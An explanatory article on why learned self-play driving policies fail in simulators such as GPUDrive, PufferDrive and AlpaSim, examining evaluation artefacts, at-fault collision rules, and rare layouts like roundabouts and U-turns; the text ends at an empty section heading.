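# Why learned driving policies fail in simulation: rare road layouts, coordination with other vehicles, and fixed time horizons

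## How driving policies are trained and tested in simulation

A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, or into a short planned path that a controller follows. Learning to drive by trial and error takes more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, so researchers do most of this training and testing in simulation. They divide the work into scenes, each a simulated traffic situation with a map, starting positions and usually a goal for each controlled vehicle.

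In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that reached 99.81% of its goals in 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. They attributed the worst of the remaining failures to rare or awkward road layouts, encounters that vehicles have to resolve together, and goals too distant to reach in the time allowed. Judging these explanations requires knowing how the test works, because a car can fail a simulated scene by driving badly or because the car behind it is replaying recorded motion and cannot brake to avoid a collision.

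### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, a policy receives one recorded moment and returns a plan, and the test scores the plan without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and its actions determine what it observes next.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results because errors build on one another in closed loop. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and its plan points one degree too far left, following that plan for four seconds would take it 40 m forward and leave it 0.7 m to the left of where it should be. An open-loop test records the 0.7 m error and moves to the next recorded moment, where the car is back on the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the car stays 0.7 m to the left, perhaps pointing at the kerb, and the next plan starts from there.

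NAVSIM, the benchmark developers mostly use to compare planners that drive from camera images, is open-loop in this sense. It scores four-second plans, and *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its test states lie on or near the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven planners to compare the distance between planned and recorded paths with a driving score from closed-loop runs. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners with smaller distances always had higher driving scores. With only seven planners, that result is indistinguishable from chance. UniAD, a camera-based planner, had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score.

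NAVSIM's own score, which also counts collisions, departures from the road and progress, did far better in the same comparison, at 0.90 over eight planners. But it does not predict results well in every simulator. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, tested a planner called DrivoR that scores 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, and it scored only 0.349 out of 1 in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. Another planner, py123d_garage, scores 88.6 on NAVSIM but scored 0.774 in AlpaSim. It had the advantage of training on recordings from the same source as the AlpaSim test, but the reversal is still large.

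### Simulators

The fastest simulators leave out images. GPUDrive, which Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) built for large-scale training, represents vehicles as boxes and roads as chains of line segments. Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of more than 100,000 short recordings of real traffic. A policy receives positions and speeds as numbers, so the simulator can run over a million steps per second on one graphics processor (GPU). However, GPUDrive does not properly represent lanes, and roughly 2% of goals are unreachable because the dataset mislabels something passable, such as a car park exit, as a solid road edge. Vehicles with such goals replay their recorded movements.

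Waymax is a similar simulator built on the same recordings. PufferDrive is a faster successor to GPUDrive. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *PufferDrive 2.0* that it runs about 300,000 training steps per second on one GPU, and that results which took 24 hours in GPUDrive take about 15 minutes.

CARLA, by contrast, is a game-engine world with synthetic towns, simulated cameras and detailed vehicle physics. Its traffic reacts to the tested car, but its images are artificial, a trade-off that *WorldOcc* (2026) also notes. CARLA is commonly used to test policies, but it is too slow to be a good place to train them from scratch. Moving a policy from one kind of simulator to the other can also cause failures. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive that made no meaningful progress in CARLA because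 they steered too much or too little. The policies coped only after the researchers randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration during training.

Photorealistic simulators rebuild a street in three dimensions from a recorded drive. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator does this. A neural reconstruction, typically a cloud of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, supplies the camera images. A separate ground mesh and map supply the geometry for detecting collisions and departures from the road. At each step, AlpaSim renders the camera views from wherever the policy has driven the car, so if the car drifts left, the policy receives images from further left.

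The reconstruction is faithful only near the path of the original recording, so AlpaSim keeps the car within a corridor extending 4 m on either side of that path (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026, *Argus*). A car that leaves the corridor sideways, leaves the road or causes a collision scores zero. A completed scene scores min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the share of the route covered, so covering 60% of the route earns 0.75 and covering 80% or more earns 1. Scenes last about 20 seconds on one of AlpaSim's two tracks and 5.5 seconds on the other. HUGSIM applies the same general idea to 436 scenarios from four driving datasets, and Odyssey applies it to 100 longer routes.

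### Imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The training program feeds the network a recorded moment, compares its output with what the human did, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. This requires no simulator, but it sometimes takes a lot of data. Yin and colleagues compare their policy with one planner trained on 1,800 hours of driving and another trained on 80,000. Because the recordings contain few examples of a car in trouble, a policy that has drifted from the human's path has little relevant training, and its next error tends to be larger. Open-loop tests hide this weakness. A common remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy drive, has an expert label the states it reaches, and adds those to the training data.

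Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a reward instead of a recorded driver's actions. The designer decides what raises or lowers the reward, and the policy shifts towards actions that have led to more of it. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its full value. Most driving work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected from that state, and raises or lowers the action's probability to match. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update.

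The policy optimizes the reward as written, even where the reward is flawed. Sisask and colleagues penalized vehicles for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection. Some vehicles drove around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

In self-play, copies of one policy control all or most vehicles in a scene, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does, and every vehicle supplies training data. Sisask and colleagues placed 32 vehicles at a time in a 200 m square of a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each its own random reward weights, so that some prioritised avoiding collisions above almost everything else and others largely ignored them. One of their models trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single GPU. Their approach followed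 Gigaflow, a 2025 system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long self-play test. However, self-play does not guarantee that the resulting habits suit human traffic.

### Moving the surrounding traffic

Under log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Human drivers produced these movements, but they may no longer fit the situation. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind runs into it. Benchmarks usually count only at-fault collisions, those that the rules attribute to the tested car, which is intended to exclude such cases.

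The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) makes the other cars react, within narrow limits. It is a formula for the acceleration of a car that follows its lane behind another:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it aims for. When both cars travel at the same speed, s\* is a minimum distance plus the distance covered in a set time. If the minimum distance is 2 m and the set time is 1.5 seconds, a car at 10 m/s aims for a gap of 17 m. If v₀ is 15 m/s and the actual gap is 34 m, the formula gives a little over half of the maximum acceleration. At a gap of 10 m, it gives braking at about twice the maximum acceleration. The formula doesn't cover swerving, or two drivers working out who goes first at a junction.

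nuPlan, another large driving dataset with its own simulator, gives planners separate closed-loop scores for replayed and for reactive traffic, as *CarPLAN* (2026) describes.

The remaining option is learned agents, which can steer around an obstacle or negotiate a gap. They also have quirks. For example, Kazemkhani and colleagues call the agents that come with GPUDrive extremely aggressive about reaching their goals.

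The choice of traffic can greatly change a result. Yin and colleagues trained a policy by self-play alone and tested it in AlpaSim, which replays logs. It scored 61.1 out of 100. After further training that mixed self-play with replayed scenes, amounting to under 1% of the original training, it scored 89.3. They attribute the lower score partly to rear-end collisions with cars that could not slow down, and partly to highway speeds that the self-play maps did not allow. Neither problem is a general inability to drive, and their figures do not show how much each contributed.

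### The 2025 self-play experiment

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policy by self-play in GPUDrive. Each Waymo scene lasts nine seconds at ten updates per second, which gives 91 steps including the initial one. Each vehicle starts at its recorded position, and its goal is the point where its human driver ended up. Coming within 2 m of the goal counts as success. The human driver covered the distance in the same nine seconds, so the policy should be able to as well. One policy drives up to 64 vehicles in a scene, controlling each from that vehicle's own observation. The simulation leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

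That observation is a list of about 3,000 numbers. It covers the vehicle's speed and size, the relative position of its goal, whether it is currently in a collision, up to 200 points of the road map, and the position, heading, speed and size of other vehicles. Road points and other vehicles are included only if they are within 50 m, but the goal's position is included at any distance. The policy has no memory of earlier observations, so it cannot directly distinguish a car that has just started braking from one that has been slowing for three seconds. The observation also does not indicate which cars are parked.

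At each step the policy picks one of seven accelerations, evenly spaced from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of 13 steering-wheel angles, from half a turn one way to half a turn the other in steps of 30 degrees. That gives 7 × 13 = 91 combinations. (The match with the 91 time steps is a coincidence.)

The reward has only three terms:

- +1.0 for reaching the goal
- −0.75 for a collision
- −0.75 for an off-road event, meaning that the vehicle touches or crosses a road edge

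A vehicle that reaches its goal disappears from the scene, because the researchers saw no good way to define what it should do next. A vehicle that crashes keeps driving and can receive further penalties. Discounting aside, a vehicle that collides once and then reaches its goal earns 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25, while one that stays put earns nothing. A vehicle with no collision-free route to its goal therefore earns more by colliding once and continuing than by waiting.

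Cornelisse and colleagues considered other ways to handle crashes. Stopping the vehicles is closest to reality, but the rest of the traffic then has to learn to drive round the wrecks. Removing them is simple, but it cuts episodes short and can leave some situations hard to reach in training. Letting them continue gives the policy more varied experience, but early driving is mostly random and may collect so many penalties that vehicles learn to freeze. The researchers' remedy is to keep the policy trying varied actions long enough to find some goals. The experiments in *Comfort by Construction* (2026), which use PufferDrive and Waymo scenes of the same length, instead remove vehicles on collision.

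The network is small, with about 50,000 parameters, and training took a day on one GPU. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the training with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes. With 10,000 or more scenes, they found no significant difference in performance between scenes the policy had trained on and scenes it had not. The table gives their results under two ways of counting.

| Vehicles counted | Goal reached | Collided | Off-road |
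| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All controlled vehicles, 10,000 unseen scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| Only vehicles that start more than 2 m from their goal | 99.40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The lower row is the fairer measure of driving. According to Kazemkhani and colleagues, 25 to 75% of the vehicles in many Waymo scenes start at or very near their goals, most obviously parked cars. Each counts as a success for staying where it is. If six of a scene's ten vehicles are parked and one of the other four leaves the road, the off-road rate is 10% across all ten vehicles but 25% across the four that had to drive.

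Leaving such vehicles out roughly triples the share of missed goals, from 0.19% to 0.60%, and doubles the off-road rate. The collision rate barely changes, probably because parked cars also get hit. Cornelisse and colleagues give the stricter figures in a note to their training results and do not specify which scenes they cover. The missing detail is unlikely to matter much, since 99.84% of goals are reached on training scenes and 99.81% on unseen ones.

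These failure rates are very low compared with those of the imitation-trained traffic models of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues cite two leading models that collide in 5 to 6% of scenarios and leave the road in 6 to 12%, and claim at least a 15-fold reduction. Dividing the published rates gives an 11- to 14-fold reduction for collisions and at least a 19-fold reduction for off-road events. The comparison is loose because those models are meant to resemble human traffic rather than reach an assigned point.

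The same policy crashes far more often than human drivers do. A collision rate of 0.5% per nine-second scene is equivalent to one crash every half hour, which is also the researchers' own estimate. At 60 km/h, that is one crash every 30 km, compared with the one per 24,800 km they cite for human drivers in San Francisco. Small rates per vehicle also add up in a crowded scene. In about 9% of the unseen scenes, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal.

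## How the remaining failures were sorted into three causes

Cornelisse and colleagues arrived at their three explanations (rare layouts, coordination and lack of time) by looking through the worst of the failed scenes. The explanations can be only as reliable as the choice of scenes and the comparisons they made.

### Outcomes, failure modes and causes

An outcome is what the simulator records: a collision, an off-road event or a timeout. A failure mode is a recurring condition under which a policy fails, and a cause is whatever would have to change for the failures to stop. For example, when a lorry clips the kerb on a small roundabout, the outcome is an off-road event. It is a failure mode if lorries do this on most small roundabouts. The cause might be that the policy met few roundabouts in training, that its steering choices are too coarse for a long vehicle, or that a car alongside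 left the lorry no room. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the outcome alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Cornelisse and colleagues call the outcomes themselves "failure modes". This usage is common in the field but can mislead, because outcomes depend on the simulation's rules as well as on the driving. *CounterPlay* (2026), from the University of Freiburg, reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or stays deadlocked. But timeouts were the rarest outcome in the 2025 test, where 0.14% of vehicles missed their goals without crashing or leaving the road.

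The 2025 reward may explain part of this difference, because under it a vehicle earns more by forcing its way through a blocked gap than by waiting. The published averages fit this explanation. Overall, 0.19% of vehicles missed their goals, so only about 0.05% both missed the goal and had a collision or an off-road event. Since 0.44% collided, roughly 90% or more of those vehicles still reached their goals. A dispute over who goes first can therefore end in a collision under one set of rules and in a timeout under another.

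### What the 2025 analysis counted

A scene counts as solved only if none of its controlled vehicles fails. Of the 10,000 unseen scenes, 896 were unsolved, although the paper's limitations section gives the number as 862. When Cornelisse and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025, they kept the 896 figure, removed the sentence containing 862 and moved the analysis to an appendix. They also cited lower failure rates for imitation-trained traffic models and reduced their claimed improvement over those models from at least 15-fold to about fourfold.

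Almost all the unsolved scenes contained a single failure, presumably with a crash between two vehicles counted as one. This is what one would expect if failures were rare and scattered. If each of n vehicles fails independently with probability p, the chance that a scene contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 15 vehicles fails independently with probability 0.6%, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 8.6%. A policy that gets 99.4% of vehicles through can therefore leave about one 15-vehicle scene in twelve unsolved.

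The figure of 15 vehicles is an assumption. In a sample of 512 Waymo scenes, Kazemkhani and colleagues found an average of 10.8 vehicles that had to drive more than 2 m, though the number varied widely between scenes. With 10.8 vehicles, the formula gives 6.3%. Failures are also only approximately independent, because a crash between two controlled vehicles counts as a failure for both.

Crowded scenes will be overrepresented in a list of failed scenes even if crowding doesn't make any vehicle drive worse. If each vehicle has a 0.6% chance of failing, a scene with three vehicles has a 1.8% chance of containing a failure, and a scene with 40 has a 21% chance. A high share of crowded scenes among the failures is therefore not enough to show that crowding causes them.

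Cornelisse and colleagues also computed the correlation, across the unsolved scenes, between the share of vehicles that collided and the share that left the road. It was 0.0135, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which they took as a sign that errors are spread across scenes. This correlation is hard to interpret because the calculation includes only scenes in which something failed. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 scenes contain a collision, 400 contain an off-road event, and the two are unrelated. By chance, 20 scenes will contain both. Of the 880 scenes with at least one of these failures, 480 have only a collision and 380 have only an off-road event, so within this group the correlation between the two is about −0.95.

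Timeouts and variation in how many vehicles fail would weaken that negative correlation but not remove it. A near-zero correlation among failed scenes therefore suggests, if anything, that collisions and off-road events occur together more often than expected by chance across the whole test set, which crowding alone could cause. It also fits poorly with the observation that almost every unsolved scene has just one failure.

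### The three proposed causes

To find out what made scenes difficult, Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure: collisions, off-road events and missed goals. The table lists their findings.

| Proposed cause | Outcomes they link to it | Examples they give | Figures they give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare or difficult layouts | Off-road events | Roundabouts, tight corners, narrow lane entries, car parks; large vehicles struggle most | 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates were roundabouts |
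| Coordination | Collisions | Intersections, fast highways, crowded scenes where one vehicle must let another pass | None |
| Running out of time | Collisions and off-road events | Distant goals that lead vehicles to squeeze past others or through narrow lanes | None |

The researchers sorted scenes by outcome, and the causes they propose closely follow those categories. They attribute off-road events mostly to roads, and collisions mostly to other vehicles. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses but a weak way to test them, since a vehicle can leave the road while swerving to avoid a car, or hit a car because the lane is too narrow for both.

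Cornelisse and colleagues define a scene's collision rate as the share of its vehicles that collide, and they acknowledge that this measure is biased towards scenes with few vehicles. A crash between two vehicles gives a rate of 67% in a scene of three vehicles and 5% in a scene of 40. If they ranked scenes by this rate, the worst 0.5% would tend to have few vehicles, so finding crowded scenes among them would support the coordination explanation. They do not report how many of these scenes were crowded.

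### Base rates and confounding

The only number given for any of the three causes is the 15% for roundabouts. If the worst 0.5% means 0.5% of the 10,000 test scenes, each category contains 50 scenes, and 15% of 50 is seven or eight. With only 50 scenes, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. If it instead means 0.5% of the 896 unsolved scenes, each category contains four or five scenes, and 15% of those is less than one.

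Whether even 15% is high depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all scenes, solved or not, that contain a roundabout. Take eight roundabouts among the worst 50:

- If 1% of test scenes contain a roundabout, then eight of those 100 scenes are among the worst, compared with 42 of the other 9,900. Roundabout scenes are about 19 times as likely to be there.
- If 16% of test scenes contain one, roundabout scenes are no more likely to be there than any others.

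Cornelisse and colleagues give no base rate for roundabouts in the Waymo recordings, and a published one is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from other datasets. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which plans where to record new driving data, counts four roundabouts in all of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes. A map search found 33 that trucks can use within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany. These are counts of places, and a recording car can pass the same roundabout many times, so they can't be used to calculate a share of scenes. But the Waymo recordings also come from American cities, so the true base rate is probably far below 15%. Roundabouts are therefore probably over-represented among the worst scenes, though nobody has measured by how much.

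The other examples are weaker evidence. City driving is full of intersections, so a list of failures will contain many of them whatever the cause. Showing that intersections are hard would require a control group of solved scenes, inspected in the same way, with fewer intersections, which the 2025 analysis does not have.

A control group would not remove confounding, in which two conditions tend to occur together and a comparison meant to isolate one also picks up the effect of the other. Roundabouts, for example, have an unusual shape and also require entering drivers to give way to traffic already going round. The 15% figure comes from the scenes with the most collisions, although it appears in a passage about off-road events, so it could support the coordination explanation as well as the layout one.

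Goal distance is confounded with speed. To reach its goal within nine seconds, as the human driver did, a vehicle has to average 20 m/s (72 km/h) if the goal is 180 m along the road, but only 5 m/s if it is 45 m away. If scenes with distant goals produce more crashes, the cause might be the deadline or the shorter time to react at higher speed.

Cornelisse and colleagues write that crowding and unusual layouts compound each other, and that a distant goal can make either worse. Compounding can be measured by comparing failure rates. Suppose the policy fails in 1% of ordinary scenes, 3% of scenes with only a rare layout, and 4% of scenes that are only crowded. If the two effects merely add, it should fail in 1 + 2 + 3 = 6% of scenes with both, and a higher rate would be evidence of compounding. The 2025 analysis doesn't report any of these four rates. Fifty scenes per category would be too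 few to estimate them well, but the full 10,000 might be enough.

A better test is to choose the condition first and then look at the failures. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did this for coordination in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, selecting scenes by how often vehicles' recorded paths cross. Researchers can also change one condition and keep the rest of the scene the same, as the 2025 team did when they moved goals behind the vehicles.

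### Failures that belong to the simulator

Some failures would occur however well the policy drove. The clearest case is the roughly 2% of goals that lie behind mislabelled road edges, which Kazemkhani and colleagues estimated would cap the goal-reaching rate at around 98%. The 2025 policy exceeded that rate, so either GPUDrive must have excluded most of these goals from the score, or vehicles must have reached them by driving across the false edges, which the simulator records as both an off-road event and a goal reached.

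Even a few missed labels would matter, because only 0.6% of the vehicles that had to drive went off-road. If a quarter of the unreachable goals were missed, 0.5% of vehicles would be affected, which could account for most of the off-road failures. The mislabelled edges include car park exits, and car parks are on the 2025 list of difficult layouts, so some of the failures there may be due to mistakes in the map.

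Recorded human driving does not score perfectly either. Sisask and colleagues report that the human drivers in their Waymo test went off-road at a rate of 0.32% and collided at a rate of 0.61%. When the 2026 team replayed the recording car's own movements through PufferDrive, the car left the road in 0.8% of scenes and never collided. Cornelisse and colleagues had assumed in 2025 that both human rates were near zero. Their policy's off-road rate of 0.3 to 0.6% is about what the benchmark records for human drivers who, as far as anyone knows, stayed on the road. These rates come from different simulators and selections of vehicles, and the policy may fail in different scenes from the humans. Still, the off-road count is probably the least trustworthy of the three outcomes.

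Collisions have their own artefacts, and the most thorough accounting of them comes from the developers of Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, reviewed every collision their policy had in two benchmarks. In Waymax it had 187 in 44,097 scenes:

- 104 (55.6%) came from the surrounding IDM traffic, for example when a car swerved straight into the tested one. Waymax's IDM cars adjust their speed but follow a recorded path, so they change lanes where the human did, whether or not the lane is free.
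- 78 (41.7%) began with the tested car already overlapping something, typically a pedestrian.
- Five (2.7%) were avoidable and the policy's fault.

In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Invalid starting positions or sensor noise caused nine, including cases where vehicles appeared inside the tested car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

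Gigaflow's collision rate in Waymax falls from 0.42% of scenes to 0.01% when only avoidable collisions are counted. The developers were judging their own policy and could have been generous in calling collisions "unavoidable", though they published videos of every case. Even allowing for that, artefacts make up a growing share of failures as policies improve. The 78 bad starts amount to about 0.18% of scenes. They would account for less than a twentieth of the collisions of a policy that collides in 5% of scenes, but they accounted for two-fifths of Gigaflow's.

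These proportions do not apply to the 896 scenes. The 2025 test had no pedestrians, and nearly all the moving vehicles could react. The exceptions replayed their recordings because their goals were unreachable, and a replayed vehicle will drive into anything in its path. If 2% of vehicles are replayed and they are spread at random, then with 10.8 vehicles per scene, about one scene in five contains at least one. Cornelisse and colleagues counted every contact as a collision and did not report how many involved a replayed vehicle.

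### At-fault rules

How well at-fault scoring removes such cases depends on how the rule assigns blame. In their 2026 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues used a rule from NAVSIM under which the tested car is at fault only if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and it is moving towards that vehicle. The tested car is therefore not at fault when a replayed vehicle hits it from behind, and usually not when one hits it from the side.

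The rule uses only the moment of impact, so it misclassifies collisions that were already unavoidable. Suppose a replayed car travelling at 5 m/s cuts in 3 m ahead of a tested car travelling at 10 m/s. If the tested car brakes instantly at 4 m/s², the hardest braking available in the 2025 experiment, the gap still shrinks by 5²/(2 × 4) = 3.1 m before the speeds match. The tested car cannot avoid the collision, yet the rule classifies it as at fault. The 2026 team acknowledge that some of their at-fault collisions are such cut-ins. A vehicle that appears just ahead of the tested car causes the same problem.

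The opposite mistake occurs when the tested car cuts in and the vehicle behind hits it. The impact is at the side or rear, so the tested car is not classed as at fault under the rule, even though it created the danger. Such cases made up 11% of the Waymo failures that Sisask and colleagues inspected.

Yin and colleagues train their policy with a different rule, which treats the tested car as rear-ended if the other vehicle touches its rear bumper but not its front one. The collision still ends the episode and carries a penalty of 0.5, so the policy keeps some incentive to avoid being hit from behind. Side impacts do not get this treatment, which closes part of the gap in the NAVSIM rule, but a car that cuts in and is hit squarely on its rear bumper still benefits.

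The choice of rule can change which policy looks safer. The table gives results from the 2026 experiments, in which one car drove among replayed human traffic in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes.

| Training | Any collision | At-fault collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play without human data | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human driving | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Imitation learning on 52 days of human driving | 4.4% | 1.6% |

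The imitation-trained policy collides more often than the one trained by self-play without human data when every contact is counted, but less often when only at-fault collisions are. The second gap is no larger than the half-point uncertainty on the self-play figure. Excluding collisions that weren't the car's fault removes almost two-thirds of the imitation policy's collisions but less than a quarter of the self-play policy's. One possible reason is that the imitation policy hesitates more. It covered 88.5% of its route on average, while the self-play policy covered all of it, and a car that stops in replayed traffic is likely to be hit from behind. Some of those impacts are artefacts, because a human driver would have braked. Others may happen because the car stopped where no sensible driver would, but both kinds are excluded.

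## Roundabouts and other layouts that are rare in the training data

Roundabouts are probably over-represented among the worst scenes of the 2025 test, but that doesn't explain why the policy fails on them. The training data may contain too few roundabouts, which more examples would fix, or roundabouts may be hard for the policy in a way that more examples might not fix.

### Rarity and difficulty

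To test whether a policy fails on a layout because it is rare in the training data or because it is hard, researchers can add examples of the layout, keep everything else the same, and measure again on examples the policy has not trained on. For example, a policy might fail 4% of the time on roundabouts and 0.6% elsewhere. If training on ten times as many roundabouts lowers the 4% to 0.6%, rarity explains the whole gap. If the rate stays at 4%, the layout is hard for that policy. If it falls to 2%, rarity explains at least 2 of the 3.4 percentage points, and more examples might remove the rest.

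A layout can also be rare because the training set has few different examples of it or because the policy spends little of its training on it. In the 2025 experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 800 scenes at a time and redrew them uniformly at random every 2 million steps. If 1% of scenes contain a roundabout, about eight of the 800 do, whether the full training set has 10,000 scenes or 100,000. The larger set has 1,000 different roundabout scenes instead of 100, but the policy still spends about 1% of its training on them.

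Rare layouts have little influence on training because each update averages over everything in the batch. Suppose a change to the network would cut failures on roundabouts by 3 percentage points and raise them everywhere else by 0.05 points. If roundabouts make up 1% of the data, the overall gain is 0.03 points and the loss is 0.0495, so training will tend not to make the change. Training on roundabouts more often would alter that, but a larger dataset with the same mix would not.

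### What a roundabout requires

In a country that drives on the right, traffic goes anticlockwise around a roundabout. A car enters a single-lane roundabout with a lane radius of 15 m from the south and leaves to the west, the equivalent of a left turn. When it enters, its exit is 21 m away in a straight line but 71 m away along the lane. The car moves away from its exit for the first quarter of the circle, until it is 30 m from it. It is back to 21 m only after half a circle, or 47 m of driving.

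The 2025 policy receives its goal's position but no route. In most Waymo scenes the goal is in front of the vehicle, so steering roughly towards it while avoiding the road edges usually works. On this roundabout, steering towards the goal would send the car towards the central island. The car has to drive away from the goal before it can reach it, and the policy has to infer this from the road points within 50 m. When there are more than 200 of those points, the policy receives only a random selection, which can leave out parts of a complicated junction.

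The steering is also unusual, because the car steers right to enter, left to follow the ring and right again to leave. At 6 m/s on a 15 m radius, it turns 23 degrees per second for as long as it stays on the ring, whereas an ordinary left turn ends after 90 degrees. A three-quarter circle takes about 12 seconds at that speed, which is longer than a whole Waymo scene, so recordings of this manoeuvre will often end partway round the ring, and the goal will be placed there. The policy may therefore get little practice at the complete manoeuvre, even on the roundabouts in its training data.

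A driver waiting to enter a roundabout also has to guess whether an approaching car will leave at the exit before the driver's entry or keep circulating. *ROSA-RL* (2026), which develops a system that advises vehicles on their speed as they approach a roundabout, treats guessing this intention as a key difficulty. Human drivers get some help from the other car's indicators and its movement over the last second or two. The 2025 policy has neither indicators nor recent movement to go on, and a car about to leave can have almost the same position, heading and speed as one about to stay.

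*Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes rarity as a factor by training policies only on a roundabout, in the MetaDrive simulator. A network that was trained with plain PPO and set acceleration and steering directly succeeded 67.5% of the time, while the full system succeeded 96.25% of the time. In the full system, the network outputs a speed and a curvature, and a controller that plans several steps ahead follows the resulting path within error limits that tighten over time. A safety filter then corrects any action that would bring the car too close to another vehicle.

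All the published success rates are multiples of 1/80, so each probably comes from about 80 runs. That makes the 67.5% uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the gap to 96.25% is far too large to be chance. The policy trained only on roundabouts and still failed about a third of the time, so rarity in the training data doesn't explain those failures. The layout alone doesn't set the failure rate either, because success on the same road dropped to 38.75% when Li and colleagues removed only the tightening error limits from their full system.

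However, the training was small-scale, with four copies of the simulator running in parallel, and the 2025 policy does far better than 67.5% across its scenes as a whole. Li and colleagues also did not train the same network on an ordinary intersection, so their results don't show that roundabouts are harder than other junctions.

Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023) had already tried giving a policy extra data for a neglected layout in *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*. They trained an imitation policy on nuScenes, which has only four roundabouts, and tested it on a roundabout in a simple simulator called highway-env, where it never succeeded. The same network succeeded 95% of the time after training on simulated driving, most of it at roundabouts. But that training data also came from highway-env, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing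 roundabouts from the effect of seeing the simulator.

As a cleaner test, they also removed single situations from the simulated training data. Without examples of a vehicle blocking the lane, collisions in that situation rose from 14% to 70%. Without examples of approaching the roundabout behind another car, success there fell only from 100% to 98%, presumably because the policy had learned from other scenes to keep its distance. So leaving a situation out of the training data can do little harm if the policy can learn what it needs elsewhere. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the blocked-lane collisions, since they occurred 14% of the time even when the training data included that situation.

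### Goals behind the vehicle

The 2025 paper by Cornelisse and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of how rarity affects a large self-play policy, in this case for turning round. They searched about 129,000 training scenes, with 4.2 million vehicles that a policy could control. About 0.73% of the vehicles made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse. Most of the reversing vehicles were backing out of a parking space, with a goal immediately behind them.

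The researchers then took 13 test scenes, with 27 vehicles in total, and moved each vehicle's goal to a point behind it. They chose scenes in which the new goals were valid and reachable. The roads, starting positions and number of vehicles stayed the same.

| Average over the 13 scenes | Goal reached | Collided | Off-road | Missed the goal without a crash or off-road event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
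| Original goals | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals behind the vehicles | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 41.7% |

The 53.5% is uncertain by more than 20 points either way, because there were so few scenes and results varied widely between them, but the drop is still unmistakable. Most of the failures were timeouts rather than crashes, so the usual problem was that vehicles didn't find a way to turn round in nine seconds.

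Cornelisse and colleagues next took a policy trained on 10,000 ordinary scenes and continued training it on the 13 altered ones. Within 15 minutes it reached every goal. The earlier failures therefore came from a lack of training on such scenes. The roads had room for the manoeuvre, nine seconds was long enough, and a network of that size could learn what to do from those observations.

But the researchers tested the policy on the same 13 scenes they had tuned it on. At the speed of the original training run, 15 minutes of tuning is about 21 million steps. One pass through the scenes takes at most 27 × 91 = 2,457 steps, so the policy could have repeated each scene more than 8,000 times, which is ample opportunity to memorise 27 routes. To find out whether it had learned to make U-turns in general, the researchers would have to move the goals in other scenes and test it there. It would also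 help to repeat the ordinary test, since 15 minutes of training on only U-turns could make the policy worse at everything else.

U-turns may also not have been rare in absolute terms. At a rate of 0.73% of vehicles, 10,000 training scenes would contain more than 2,000 U-turns. The researchers noticed a lack of goals that required a complex U-turn, so the policy may have seen plenty of easy ones and almost none like those in the test. Counting roundabouts would present the same problem. A dataset can contain hundreds in which the driver takes the first exit, which is little more than a right turn, and very few in which the driver goes most of the way round.

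The experiment is indirect evidence about roundabouts. Heading straight for the goal works badly both when the goal is behind the car and when it is across the central island, and the experiment suggests that training can correct this behavior. The experiment did not involve giving way to circulating traffic or choosing an exit.

### More training maps

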